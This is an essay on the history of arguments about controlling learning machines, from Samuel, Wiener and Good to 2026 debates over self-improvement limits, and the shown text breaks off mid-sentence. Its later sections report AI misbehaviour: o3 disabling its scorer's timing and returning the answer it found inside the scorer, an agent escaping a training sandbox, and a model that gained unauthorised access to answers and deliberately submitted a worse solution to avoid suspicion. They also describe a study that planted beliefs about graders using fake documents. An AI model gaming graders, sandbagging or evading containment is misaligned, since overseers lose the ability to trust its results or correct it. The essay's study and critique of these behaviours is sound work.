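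Turing's answer to Hartree, that people can give orders without knowing the consequences, counts against the claim that nothing comes out that has not gone in. Samuel wrote the learning rule and the list of features, but he had a machine find the weights because he did not know what they would be. Even if the program already determines what the machine will do next, someone worried about control still wants to know what that will be.

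The choice between magic and a mechanical view of people is a false one. You can reject magic, believe that people have free will and machines do not, and still expect a machine to produce results its owner would hate. For example, a thermostat with its wires crossed will overheat a house.

Still, Samuel was right that a machine can't acquire powers that nobody gives it, directly or indirectly. His program could only make legal moves on a board. For a learning machine to start a nuclear war, somebody would have to connect it to the weapons and trust it with the decision. In his view, whoever did that would be responsible.

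Wiener agreed about the responsibility. In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), he attacked the "gadget worshiper", who likes machines partly because they let people avoid blame for a terrible decision. He expected the official who pushed the button in an atomic war to ease his conscience this way. Wiener also answered the objection that a designer builds in all of a machine's intelligence. He wrote that this is true in one sense, but it does not mean the designer foresaw all of the machine's new habits. If Samuel had foreseen them, Wiener argued, he should have had no difficulty beating his own program, yet it beat him rather consistently for a considerable period. Wiener added that Samuel had regained the lead after more instruction and practice.

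The book explained more clearly than the article why a wrong objective is dangerous. People usually pursue what they want in stages, comparing the results so far with what they hoped for and turning back if something is wrong. If a machine does all the comparing and nobody can inspect it until it has finished, a mistake in the original order may go uncorrected until then. Wiener wrote that "a goal-seeking mechanism will not necessarily seek our goals" unless people design it to do so. He thought fail-safe devices were useful against dangers that engineers already understood, but of very little value against a danger that nobody had recognised.

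Wiener concluded that designers would have to foresee every step of the process, which is more than anyone can do. Samuel instead ran his program and corrected it when he saw that the weights were swinging wildly or that bad opponents were fooling it. That is a good way to develop a learning machine as long as the mistakes are visible and do little harm, but the designers of Wiener's war machine would get no second attempt.

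For translation, Wiener had a more practical suggestion. No set of rules could define a good translation precisely enough for a machine to learn from, so he proposed that an expert human translator act as critic and teach the machine by exercises. The machine might later need less help. A person would stay involved in correcting it, and no one would have to write down the whole objective beforehand.

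### From *Fortune* to "paranoid obsession"

Samuel (1962) held to his view in *Artificial Intelligence*, calling the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In the same article, he argued that to make machines that appear smarter than people, "man himself must be smarter than the machine". He called this a paradox and quoted it again in 1983.

Samuel developed this view for *Fortune* in October 1964, when much of the public worry about computers was about jobs. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964) reported that the checkers program now consistently beat him. This conflicts with Wiener's account from the same year, unless the program had since improved again. Samuel said it won without using any technique unknown to people. Its memory, accuracy and speed let it do in seconds a "detailed but unimaginative analysis" that would take a person years. He meant this as reassurance,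 but it supports Wiener's point about time, because nobody can check a machine's reasoning before acting on the result if checking takes years.

The paradox is also weak. Samuel's program became better at checkers than he was, although he did not know the right weights, because he knew how to set up a process that would find them. That takes skill, but the designer does not have to be better than the finished machine at the task it has learned. In the same article, Samuel expected that programs would one day instruct machines to design more powerful machines, though only after people had shown them how.

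Samuel allowed for one apparent exception. People might eventually build a machine as complex as the brain, and it might act independently of them. He guessed that this was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Nobody knew enough about how the brain's cells connect to build a reasonable copy, and he argued that people's control would increase as they came to understand thinking better.

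This exception turned out to be important. In 1959 Samuel had described two approaches to machine learning: writing an organised program for a particular task, as he did, or starting with a randomly connected network and training it by reward and punishment. He thought the second approach could lead to general-purpose learning machines but was a long way from practical use, and he joked that comparing existing networks with a flatworm's nervous system would be unfair to the worm. AlphaZero and today's language models are trained networks. Their makers did not need a wiring diagram of the brain, because training sets the strength of the connections. People can therefore make these systems more capable without understanding them better, but Samuel had relied on understanding to keep people in control.

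Samuel returned to the dispute in 1981, after Pesi Masani, a mathematician who was editing Wiener's collected works, asked him to comment on an earlier Wiener paper, *The Future of Automatic Machinery*. In comments sent that March, Samuel (1981) praised the paper as level-headed and contrasted it with the 1960 article. He wrote that Wiener had in later years developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". He found it ironic that Wiener, who died in 1964, had not lived to see that his fears were largely unjustified.

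The paper that Samuel preferred is closer to the later one than he acknowledged. In it Wiener had said the danger was that machines would be "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", not that they would threaten people with an independent will. Samuel quoted this conclusion and said it was still valid, but it also describes the bottle factory rather well. By 1981, then, he accepted that machines could carry out human mistakes but still rejected Wiener's estimate of how much harm this might do.

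Samuel had some evidence on his side. Computers had spread through business and government for two decades and had done a great deal of good, and no learning machine had started a war. But Wiener was mainly concerned with machines that learn, and hardly any existed. Samuel complained about this in his 1983 talk, where he quoted a standard handbook's statement that "learning is not noticeable in AI systems" and said it was still true. Twenty years with almost no learning machines in use could not show whether such machines were safe.

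In the same talk, Samuel admitted that his forecasts about artificial intelligence had been completely wrong. He had predicted in 1964 that within twenty years machines would learn from experience and converse freely with people. He still did not think they would have desires. Computers "are obedient servants", he said, and will learn if people tell them to and tell them how. This would hardly have reassured Wiener, who had illustrated the danger of obedient machines with the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, who nearly drowned because a broom did what he told it to.

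### Boats and stopwatches

Later researchers called Wiener's problem specification gaming. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes a famous case from OpenAI, in which an agent was trained on the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Players get points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the course, but it scored about 20% more than human players on average.

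Samuel could have said that everything the boat did came from what people had put in, since the researchers chose the score and the agent increased it. Wiener could have agreed and added that the researchers had not expected the lagoon. Both would have been right. The example closely resembles the bottle factory, except that nobody had to lose money to discover the mistake. Clark and Amodei suggested several remedies, including having people give feedback on the agent's behaviour, much as Wiener's translator would have done.

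A recent case is harder to fit into either man's account. In 2025 METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. In one task, OpenAI's model o3 had to write a program that would do a calculation quickly. Its code looked inside the scoring program, found the correct answer already worked out there, and returned it. The code also disabled a step that the scoring program needed to time it properly. On one set of research tasks, o3 did something of this kind in about 30% of its attempts. Unlike Samuel's program, which could make only legal moves, o3 could interfere with the program that scored it.

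Wiener blamed such failures on incomplete communication between two agencies foreign to each other. But METR found that models which cheated in this way could recognise, when asked, that it was not what the user wanted. Better instructions may therefore not solve the problem, and a machine that understands people well is not necessarily safer than a genie. o3 had enough information to tell the difference, but its training had not made it act accordingly. Whether such a model pursues the score for its own sake is a separate question, as is the case of the coin agent, which learned the wrong goal from a score that was correct throughout training. It is also hard to say of o3, as Samuel did of his own program, that the machine was following rules specified by the programmer. OpenAI's programmers specified how o3 would learn, but no one wrote a rule that it should tamper with the stopwatch.

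## Good's self-improving machine and the objections to it, 1962 to now

I. J. Good was a British statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes during the war. Samuel and Wiener argued about machines that people design, but Good asked what would happen once machines designed other machines. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that people could have a good enough machine design a better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly follow. It might bring Utopia or exterminate the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. He thought the important thing was to give them "the aim of serving human beings".

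### From a lizard to Newton

In 1962, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good explained how people might build a machine that could design a better one. He wrote that a human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, of which only about a million were in human form. He concluded that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the potential of a baby would cost many times more, and one with the potential of a baby Newton only a small percentage more than that. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Science would develop far faster than it ever had. He said his guess, for what it was worth, was 1978.

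The lizard argument depends on the doubtful assumption that abilities that took longer to evolve are harder to build. Evolution was not directed at producing mathematicians, and engineers need not develop abilities in the order they evolved. Samuel's program already played a fair game of checkers without any of a lizard's abilities.

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine, he concluded, would be the last invention that people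 ever needed to make.

The first step in this loop is fairly convincing. If people managed to design the machine, and it is much better at design than they are, it can probably improve on their work. But Good's definition doesn't specify how large the improvement would be, or how much would be left for the next machine to improve.

The computing pioneer B. V. Bowden said on television that nobody needs a machine as intelligent as a person, because there is an easier and more usual way of making human brains. Good replied that if such a machine were possible, one costing twice as much could probably be ultraintelligent. He offered no evidence for the factor of two.

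Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. He was wrong, but his argument concerns what happens after such a machine exists, so the missed date does not refute it. His description of the machine has held up better. He expected a very large artificial neural network, fluent in ordinary language, that would learn partly through positive and negative reinforcement.

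### "Docile enough"

People who quote Good often leave out his condition. The machine would be the last invention people needed to make only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He seems to have expected that people would not work out on their own how to control it.

The proviso is awkwardly circular. A docile machine's advice on how to keep its successors docile may be very useful, but a machine that is not docile may be working against the people it advises, on a subject where they cannot easily check the answer. So people need some way of telling which kind of machine they have before they ask. In his essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge goes further and denies that a machine of this kind would be humankind's tool at all.

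Good also considered that a selfish machine might refuse to design its own replacement. He suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. But even an unselfish machine might hesitate if it has a learned goal and cannot be sure that its successor will learn the same one. Its designers faced the same problem when they built it. This might slow the intelligence explosion, or it might give the machine a reason to work on the problem.

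Good wanted the world to end up with a single machine, controlled by the United Nations. He supposed that if America and Russia each built one first, the two machines would meet at a summit conference and decide to connect to each other.

Good's 1965 paper opened with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." By 1998 he had changed his mind. In notes for an award ceremony, quoted in Barrat's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be "extinction". He thought that international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and that people were lemmings. He still expected the explosion but no longer hoped that anyone would insist on the proviso.

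### How much each round adds

Whether self-improvement explodes depends on its returns, meaning how much each round of redesign adds. Suppose that ability is a single number, that the first machine scores 1, and that each machine designs the next. If every round adds 10%, the score after *n* rounds is

1.1ⁿ

which passes 2 in the eighth round and grows without limit. If the gain halves each time, the score is instead

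1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × …

and this product never exceeds about 1.214. Every machine in the series is better than the one that designed it, exactly as Good said, but the whole process yields an improvement of about 21%, and most of that comes in the first three rounds.

In one intermediate case, the gains are 10%, then a half of 10%, a third of 10%, a quarter of 10% and so on. The score has no upper limit, but it takes about 620 rounds to double.

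| Gain per round | Score after 10 rounds | Score after 100 rounds | Upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% every time | 2.59 | 13,781 | none |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% … | 1.33 | 1.67 | none |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% … | 1.21 | 1.21 | about 1.21 |

The length of a round matters too. A steady 10% a year is impressive, but people would have years to react. Now suppose that a machine with 10% more ability also finishes its design work 10% faster. If the first round takes a year, the second takes 1/1.1 years, the third 1/1.1², and the total time for any number of rounds is less than

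1 / (1 − 1/1.1) = 11 years

On paper the score becomes infinite before the end of the eleventh year. Physical limits would prevent that, but this pattern best deserves the word "explosion". If each round takes longer than the last because the easy improvements have gone, the same 10% gains may be barely noticeable.

Good had no figures for any of this. In a 1962 footnote he acknowledged that a brain might become too large to organise, just as businesses and countries can. The editor added in a note that some scientific problems might delay even a very good machine for a long time. Good still considered it "odds on" that machine intelligence had no ceiling. If there was one, he hoped that specially bred human geniuses might find a way past it.

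### Must somebody show the machine how?

Samuel thought that people must first show a machine how to proceed, and he applied this view to self-improvement too. He told Burck that machines might one day modify their own rules, and even their way of modifying those rules, but that people, as the originators, would necessarily stay on top.

Good agrees that people must start the process, but his argument requires them to do so only once. After that, a machine that has learned to design can teach others. People also don't need to know each improvement in advance. DiscoRL showed this on a small scale by discovering its own learning rule.

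Good had already used Samuel's program against this kind of objection. In the 1962 essay he wrote that the cliché about computers doing only what their programmers tell them was becoming less convincing, now that computers could play draughts and prove theorems. To prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, one program compared the triangle with its mirror image. Good thought some such proofs were better than those the programmers would have found.

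Samuel's objection therefore doesn't show that self-improvement is impossible. It is more relevant to the early rounds, when people still have to supply the important ideas and so largely determine the speed of the process.

### Moore's law and hard problems

Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, made a stronger case in *'Rise of the Machines' is Not a Likely Future (Op-Ed)*, his January 2015 response to an open letter about the future of AI. He traced the intelligence explosion to Moore's law, by which he meant the exponential growth in computer speed since the 1950s. He argued that more than ingenuity limits this growth, because somebody has to build the machines, production costs have also risen exponentially, and quantum physics limits how fast a transistor can work.

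Good finished his paper in May 1964, a year before Gordon Moore published the trend known as Moore's law, so he did not get the idea from Moore. His argument is about who designs the machines. But Littman's point about production still holds, because if every round needs a new chip factory, each round takes years, however clever the designer is. The main way around this is better software, which can get more ability out of existing chips.

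Littman's other argument came from the theory of computation. A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed proof that the answer is yes, where "quickly" means in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, in the sense that a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every other problem in NP.

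One of these problems asks whether a salesman can visit every city on a list and return home within a given distance. If someone proposes a route, you only have to add up the distances. Finding the route is much harder, since even 20 cities allow about 60 million billion round trips. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Littman wrote that most of the computational problems we associate with human intelligence are in this class. (He also counted the factoring of large numbers, but nobody has shown that factoring is NP-complete, and most experts doubt it.)

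If he is right, faster computers help little. For example, if the work doubles with each city added to the list, a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more cities in the same time, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A machine that relied on speed alone would soon be in the situation shown in the bottom row of the table.

But NP-completeness concerns exact answers in the worst case. A delivery company works with ordinary streets and would hardly notice a route 1% longer than the best. If a detour is never shorter than going straight, a method from 1976 quickly finds a route at most 50% longer than the shortest, and practical programs usually do much better. Some other problems are hard to approximate even roughly in the worst case. Still, nobody has shown that designing a better AI system requires perfect solutions to such problems.

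Littman explained that people get by with simple mental models of the world, accepting some loss of accuracy. "By and large, we cheat," he wrote. That is a good description, and it can apply to machines too. AlphaZero beat Stockfish by learning which moves were worth examining, without solving chess. Littman added that no computer could accurately simulate reality faster than reality itself. That is true of a complete simulation, but a machine can make useful predictions without one. A weather forecast can predict rain before it falls while leaving out nearly everything about the air.

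### Dietterich's four steps

Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, also thought in 2015 that much of the talk about explosions was misleading. Dietterich (2015), in *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*, mocked the idea that researchers were piling up a substance called "Smartonium" that might go off if they put enough of it in one place. But he did not call an explosion impossible. He argued that somebody would have to build a system that could carry out four steps over and over:

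1. It runs experiments on the world, because outside mathematics and some parts of physics, reasoning alone seldom produces new knowledge.
2. It discovers simplifying structures that let it avoid the enormous cost of solving problems by brute force.
3. It uses these discoveries to design new computing devices and algorithms.
4. It gives the new systems autonomy and resources, so that they can repeat the process.

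On the second step, Dietterich agreed with Littman that nearly all interesting reasoning problems are hard in the worst case, but said that algorithms generally improve when people find some structure that avoids the exponential computation. An intelligence explosion needs such discoveries to continue. He wrote that few engineers or computer scientists would say people have already found all the important shortcuts in their own field, though we might hope so.

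He considered regulating the third step but thought the rules would be difficult to enforce. He preferred to intervene at the fourth, by limiting the resources a design system can give to the systems it designs. To the objection that a devious machine might talk people into giving it more resources, he replied that engineers limit the resources of new systems every day when they test them, and that this is easy in practice.

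This is a sensible place to intervene because it does not require anyone to stop doing research or to settle how large the returns are. But it no longer looks "easy". In September 2026 an AI agent at OpenAI escaped from a training sandbox, a closed environment meant to limit what a program can reach. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the company paused training and testing of its most capable models afterwards.

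A further difficulty is that people can carry out the fourth step for the machine. A company that has a promising new model will usually give it computers, tools and work to do, because that is how the company makes money and builds the next model. The loop can then run with people performing one of its steps. Dietterich's closing advice covers this case: people should not grant autonomy to systems they do not understand and cannot control. Following it depends on their willingness to wait until they do understand, which engineering can't ensure.

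### The loop in late 2026

As of late 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading AI laboratories and does a growing share of their research. Good's loop is therefore partly running, though people still decide what to build and how many chips to use.

AI that writes a large share of the code does not necessarily speed up research by a large amount. Suppose that writing code takes half the time of a research project, and waiting for experiments takes the other half. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the project takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the original time, so it is about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double its speed. To go beyond that, AI has to reduce the waiting, either by choosing better experiments or by getting more from each chip. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, offers some sign of the latter, quoting a comment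 from someone at METR that a very large part of the acceleration in AI research appears to come from using computing power more efficiently. Such gains need no new factory, so they weaken Littman's point about production costs, but they could still run into diminishing returns.

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published perplexity figures going back to GPT-3.5 as a measure of the company's progress. Perplexity indicates how uncertain a model is about the next piece of a text, so lower is better. A model that always gives the correct piece a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Researchers often use its logarithm, the pretraining loss, which they measure after a model has learned from text and before any reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with his company's equivalent figures in *Measuring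 model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Loss has fallen over time at both companies.

These curves show sustained progress but not how much of it the machines caused, because the companies were also buying more chips and hiring more people. To find evidence of an explosion, researchers would have to separate these causes and show that each improvement in the models made the next one come sooner.

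Loss may not be the right thing to plot. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), reported Kaplan's comparison of several OpenAI models on Anthropic's score of overall ability. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5, and reinforcement learning accounts for much of the difference. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores lower, at 137 against 149. Progress can therefore look slow on one measure and fast on another. The table above is based on the assumption that ability is a single number, and there is no agreement on what that number is.

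Pachocki wanted to set limits. He proposed that laboratories adopt common thresholds, based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people and to require proof of adequate safeguards before each increase. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew.

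Altman and Brockman were less hopeful than Good about docile machines. Good's machine would explain how to control it, but they worried that nobody would be able to follow the explanation. They warned that even if AI were perfectly aligned, meaning that its goals fitted ours, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

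Constantin noted that the proposal did not specify the first limit, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to those that did not. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is harsh, since a rule requiring companies to demonstrate their safeguards could stop a dangerous model even if the threshold later moves. But without a numerical limit and someone to check compliance, it is hard to see how a company could be found to have broken the rule.

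Kaplan shared the aim, writing that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", but he thought loss was a poor basis for a limit. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Companies could also change their training to worsen the loss figure without making the model worse. And they might put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to make models depart from human intentions. 凤凰网 reported that he also wanted laboratories to track three other things: the ability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, which comes closest of the three to measuring Good's returns.

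On the same day as Altman and Brockman, the UK Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point and begin improving itself without human direction, a forecast that the loss curves neither confirm nor rule out. Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would include human oversight and independent checks. An agreement between governments would at least address the international competition that Good blamed in 1998. No single company can do that by pausing its own training.

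## Would a reward-driven machine turn against people? Two exchanges, 2001–2013

I. J. Good wanted people to give their machines the aim of serving human beings, but he did not explain how. In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed a method in which the machine would learn by reinforcement, with human happiness as its reward. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of AI, objected that such a machine might fill the world with tiny smiling faces. Ten years later Itamar Arel, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, argued that a general intelligence driven by reward would become an adversary, and the computer scientist William Rapaport asked why people couldn't just talk to it.

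None of the four had such a machine to examine. Today's language models converse fluently and get part of their skill from reinforcement learning, so researchers can now test parts of both disputes.

### Happiness as a reward

Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued by email in June 2006, when Yudkowsky was finishing a chapter that used the 2001 proposal as an example of failure. In his email *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) quoted Yudkowsky's message at length and answered it point by point.

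Hibbard wanted to design a machine's motives rather than restrain it with rules like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which he thought had "unresolvable ambiguities". In his 2001 proposal, a fairly simple machine would learn from human trainers to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire this recogniser into a much more capable machine to supply its reward.

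By 2004 Hibbard had given up the hard-wired recogniser. A very intelligent machine might realise that people would be happier if they could change their physical form and still count as human, and it might then alter its own recogniser. He decided that the machine should instead keep learning what people and their emotions are. In the new version, it would be rewarded for its definition of happiness when people agreed with it, and its behaviour would be rewarded according to how happy people were by that definition.

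He also tried to prevent perverse ways of raising the score. Suppose happiness runs from 0 to 10 and the machine tries to raise the average. If one person is at 8 and another at 2, the average is 5. If the unhappy person dies and drops out of the calculation, the average rises to 8, so the machine could raise its score by killing that person. Hibbard's rule was to count the dead at the lowest possible value, which would lower the average to 4. He suggested averaging happiness rather than adding it up so that the machine would gain nothing from simply increasing the population, though adding people who were happier than average would still raise the score.

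Yudkowsky called this rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. He doubted that the machine's concept of "happy person" would match its trainers', and if it didn't, rules about how to average happiness would not help.

### Tanks, clouds and smiling faces

Yudkowsky's favourite illustration was a story about a US Army neural network. Its trainers wanted it to find camouflaged tanks in photographs, but it learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones, because the weather happened to differ between the photographs with tanks and those without. The story may be a legend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a better-documented case, in which a program for diagnosing pneumonia learned to recognise which hospital had taken the X-ray.

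Hibbard replied that he had never claimed such primitive networks were adequate for intelligence. He also argued that Yudkowsky's example of the smiling faces assumed a machine intelligent enough to rule the world yet unable to tell a smiley face from a human being. He called these assumptions inconsistent and wrote that inconsistent assumptions "can be used to demonstrate anything."

Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence could tell a human smile from a smiley face. Even a crude program can do that, by checking whether two images are identical. He worried about how the machine would *classify* them, meaning which things it would group together. He imagined training it on three human smiles labeled good and twelve other things (dogs, cats, boats and a car) labeled bad. As it becomes more capable, the machine encounters eighteen new things, including human smiles, smiley faces, galaxies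 and nanofactories. Its trainers want only the human smiles to count as good, but a rule that also counts smiley faces as good fits the original fifteen examples equally well.

As a matter of logic there are

2¹⁸ = 262,144

ways to sort the new items into good and bad, and every one of them is compatible with the training examples. Any learning method will favour some of these over others, but it need not favour the one its trainers had in mind. Yudkowsky concluded that "you cannot throw computing power at this problem", because the missing information is not in the new data at all. It has to come from the state of the machine before it meets them.

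Hibbard answered that people have the same difficulty but understand each other because they broadly agree on how to classify things. A sufficiently intelligent machine, he argued, would learn to classify things as people do if it was rewarded for agreeing with them. Some cases would be borderline, but a molecular smiley face would not be one of them, since nobody thinks it is a human being.

Yudkowsky had already replied to this by arguing that the same problem applies to human agreement. If agreement is the reward, the machine has to classify what counts as agreement, and it might get its reward from tiny molecular speakers that say "Yes! Good job!" Hibbard thought this scenario repeated the earlier absurdity.

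### Understanding people and acting on it

The two men confused two failures that can look identical from outside. A machine may not know what people mean by happiness, or it may know and pursue something else. One way to tell which is to ask it whether a smiley face is a happy person. If it says yes, it has misunderstood. If it says no and goes on making smiley faces, it understands the difference but doesn't act on that understanding.

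Hibbard's charge of inconsistency is a good reply to the first failure. A machine that could take over the world would have to predict people's behaviour, and it could hardly do that with an absurd idea of what makes them happy. But the charge does not answer the second failure, because the part of a machine that predicts the world can have an accurate picture of human happiness while something much cruder supplies the reward. Hibbard's 2001 design deliberately separates prediction from reward, since engineers take the recogniser from a simple machine and freeze it before they build the clever one.

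The 2004 design is better because the definition of happiness can improve along with the machine. Its reward still depends on a signal of human agreement, though, and a machine could get people to agree by flattering, misleading or frightening them, without building any molecular speakers.

Yudkowsky's example left him open to Hibbard's reply because its lists of good and bad items make it read like an argument that the machine will misunderstand. But the sorting problem applies to goals as well as beliefs, and intelligence helps much less with goals. A learning machine can notice and correct a false belief because it leads to wrong predictions, which a wrong goal does not. The agent that ran past the coin would not have achieved its own goal any better by knowing more accurately where the coin was.

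They also had different standards for safety. According to Hibbard, Yudkowsky wanted to prove that a design would never violate certain conditions. Hibbard did not think anyone could prove that a machine would stay friendly forever, and said that "more likely" was about the best anyone could do.

Later developments have supported Hibbard on the first failure. Any current language model can explain why a smiley face is not a happy person, and it learned this mostly from human writing, which contains much of the consensus he relied on. The second failure has been harder to dismiss.

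### Arel's argument, step by step

Arel thought the danger lay in the pursuit of reward itself, whether or not a machine confused people with pictures. In his 2011 conference abstract, *Reward Driven Learning and the Risk of an Adversarial Artificial General Intelligence*, he allowed that the outcome could be "either constructive or devastating". In *Reward-Driven Learning and the Threat of an Adversarial Artificial General Intelligence Singularity*, he wrote that "one can argue" that conflict is inescapable.

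Rapaport's reply, printed after that chapter in *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Moor and colleagues, 2012), quotes its main claims. Written out in full, the argument has five steps:

1. People will inevitably build an artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning a machine with roughly human-level intelligence.
2. The way to do it may be to combine deep learning, which works out what situation the machine is in, with reinforcement learning, which decides what to do.
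3. Such a machine tries to maximise its positive surprises, which occur when things go better than it expected, and to minimise its negative ones.
4. A bonus that arrives regularly "becomes the new norm" and stops satisfying the machine, so its striving has no limit.
5. A machine with large cognitive capacity that never stops striving, and that people allow to evolve, will inevitably endanger humanity.

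Step 2 was a good forecast. AlphaZero combined a deep network with reinforcement learning, and the leading language models now do so too.

The fourth step follows from the correction rule that the robot vacuum cleaner used. Suppose a machine receives an unexpected bonus of 10 points every day and corrects its estimate by a tenth of the error. Its first surprise is 10, its second 9 and its third 8.1. After twenty bonuses the next one produces a surprise of only

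10 × 0.9²⁰ ≈ 1.2

So the bonus does become the norm. But an ordinary reinforcement learner pursues total reward, and its learning rule uses surprise only to correct its estimates. When AlphaZero wins a game it was certain to win, the surprise is zero but the reward is still +1, the maximum. Arel's conclusion would require a designer to make improvement itself the reward, or to put no upper limit on the reward. That is possible, but it isn't true of reward-driven machines in general. A machine with a limited reward might still try to protect it, a question LeCun and Russell took up in 2019.

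Step 5 also has a gap. Striving for more reward harms people only if harming them, or pushing them aside, brings more reward than serving them. That could easily be true of a machine that can seize control of its own reward. If a machine can get more reward only by doing its job better, its limitless striving might make it tiring to work with rather than dangerous.

### "Can't we just talk?"

That was the title of Rapaport's reply. He agreed with Arel that AGI was coming and did not dispute the mathematics ("Let's suppose so"). He attacked step 5, particularly the word "inevitably".

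Rapaport pointed out that humans also try to maximise their wellbeing and have sometimes endangered humanity, but have devised ways of reducing the danger. He suggested people could give machines some of the same methods. He thought Arel was assuming that machines must differ from humans in some crucial respect, and compared this to a mistake he saw in the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room. In that thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese follows rules to answer questions in Chinese, and Searle concluded that a computer running a program understands nothing either. Rapaport replied that if symbols get their meaning from links to the outside world, a computer can have those links too.

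Arel had suggested educating the machine or limiting its mental capacity. Rapaport thought Arel had overlooked something more obvious. He argued that a machine with general intelligence must be able to use language, presumably ours, and to reason consciously, for instance with an explicit system for representing knowledge rather than the tacit reasoning of a neural network. If so, "we can hope to be able to collaborate and negotiate with it".

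This objection to "inevitably" succeeds, because one plausible alternative is enough. But as a plan for avoiding conflict, it leaves out most of what makes negotiation work. An employer can bargain with a union because each can hurt the other and because courts will enforce their contract. A shared language lets them state their terms, but it doesn't give them leverage or enforce an agreement. If a machine can reach its goals without human help, people have little to offer it. People also restrain each other partly by imprisonment, so the comparison with humans is less comforting than Rapaport made it sound.

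Today's models meet his first requirement but not the second, at least in the form he described. They are neural networks, and many write out their reasoning before they answer, which looks like the explicit kind, but the writing can omit things. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding about training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8 in which neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. A monitor that reads the network's internal activity still found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of the sampled episodes. They also cite a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Negotiators would want to know about such reasoning before signing an agreement.

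### What is the model trying to please?

Højmark and colleagues, at the testing organisation Apollo Research and at OpenAI, did more than read what models write. They studied reward-seeking, here a model's tendency to do whatever it believes its grader will reward. A grader is the automated process that scores a model's answers, usually in training. OpenAI also posted the study in July 2026 as *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*.

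If the grader rewards what users want, a model that serves the users and one that serves the grader behave identically. Asking a model which it prefers is not much help. One model reasoned that it should choose the users because that was what graders would reward. The researchers therefore changed what the models believed about the grader, without mentioning the change in the test:

1. They generated thousands of fake documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. One set might describe OpenAI's grader as favouring double quotation marks in computer code, while another described the company's leadership as favouring single ones.
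2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies programming tasks and counted how often each used double quotation marks.

The measure is the difference between the copies:

gap = rate when the grader prefers double − rate when leadership prefers double

If the rates are 80% and 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. The second authority is included because a model that had read only about the grader might switch to double quotation marks after inferring that users liked them too. Quotation marks are a useful test because they don't affect what the program does, so the model has no other reason to choose one style over the other.

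To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, one each to please the grader, the users and the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified each version.

They then applied it to copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later copies sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. The results changed comparatively little during training when the documents described a conflict between users and leadership, or between either of them and a fictional European law.

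In a more worrying test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. These are the rates at which it did so, with leadership always preferring the opposite of what the grader rewarded:

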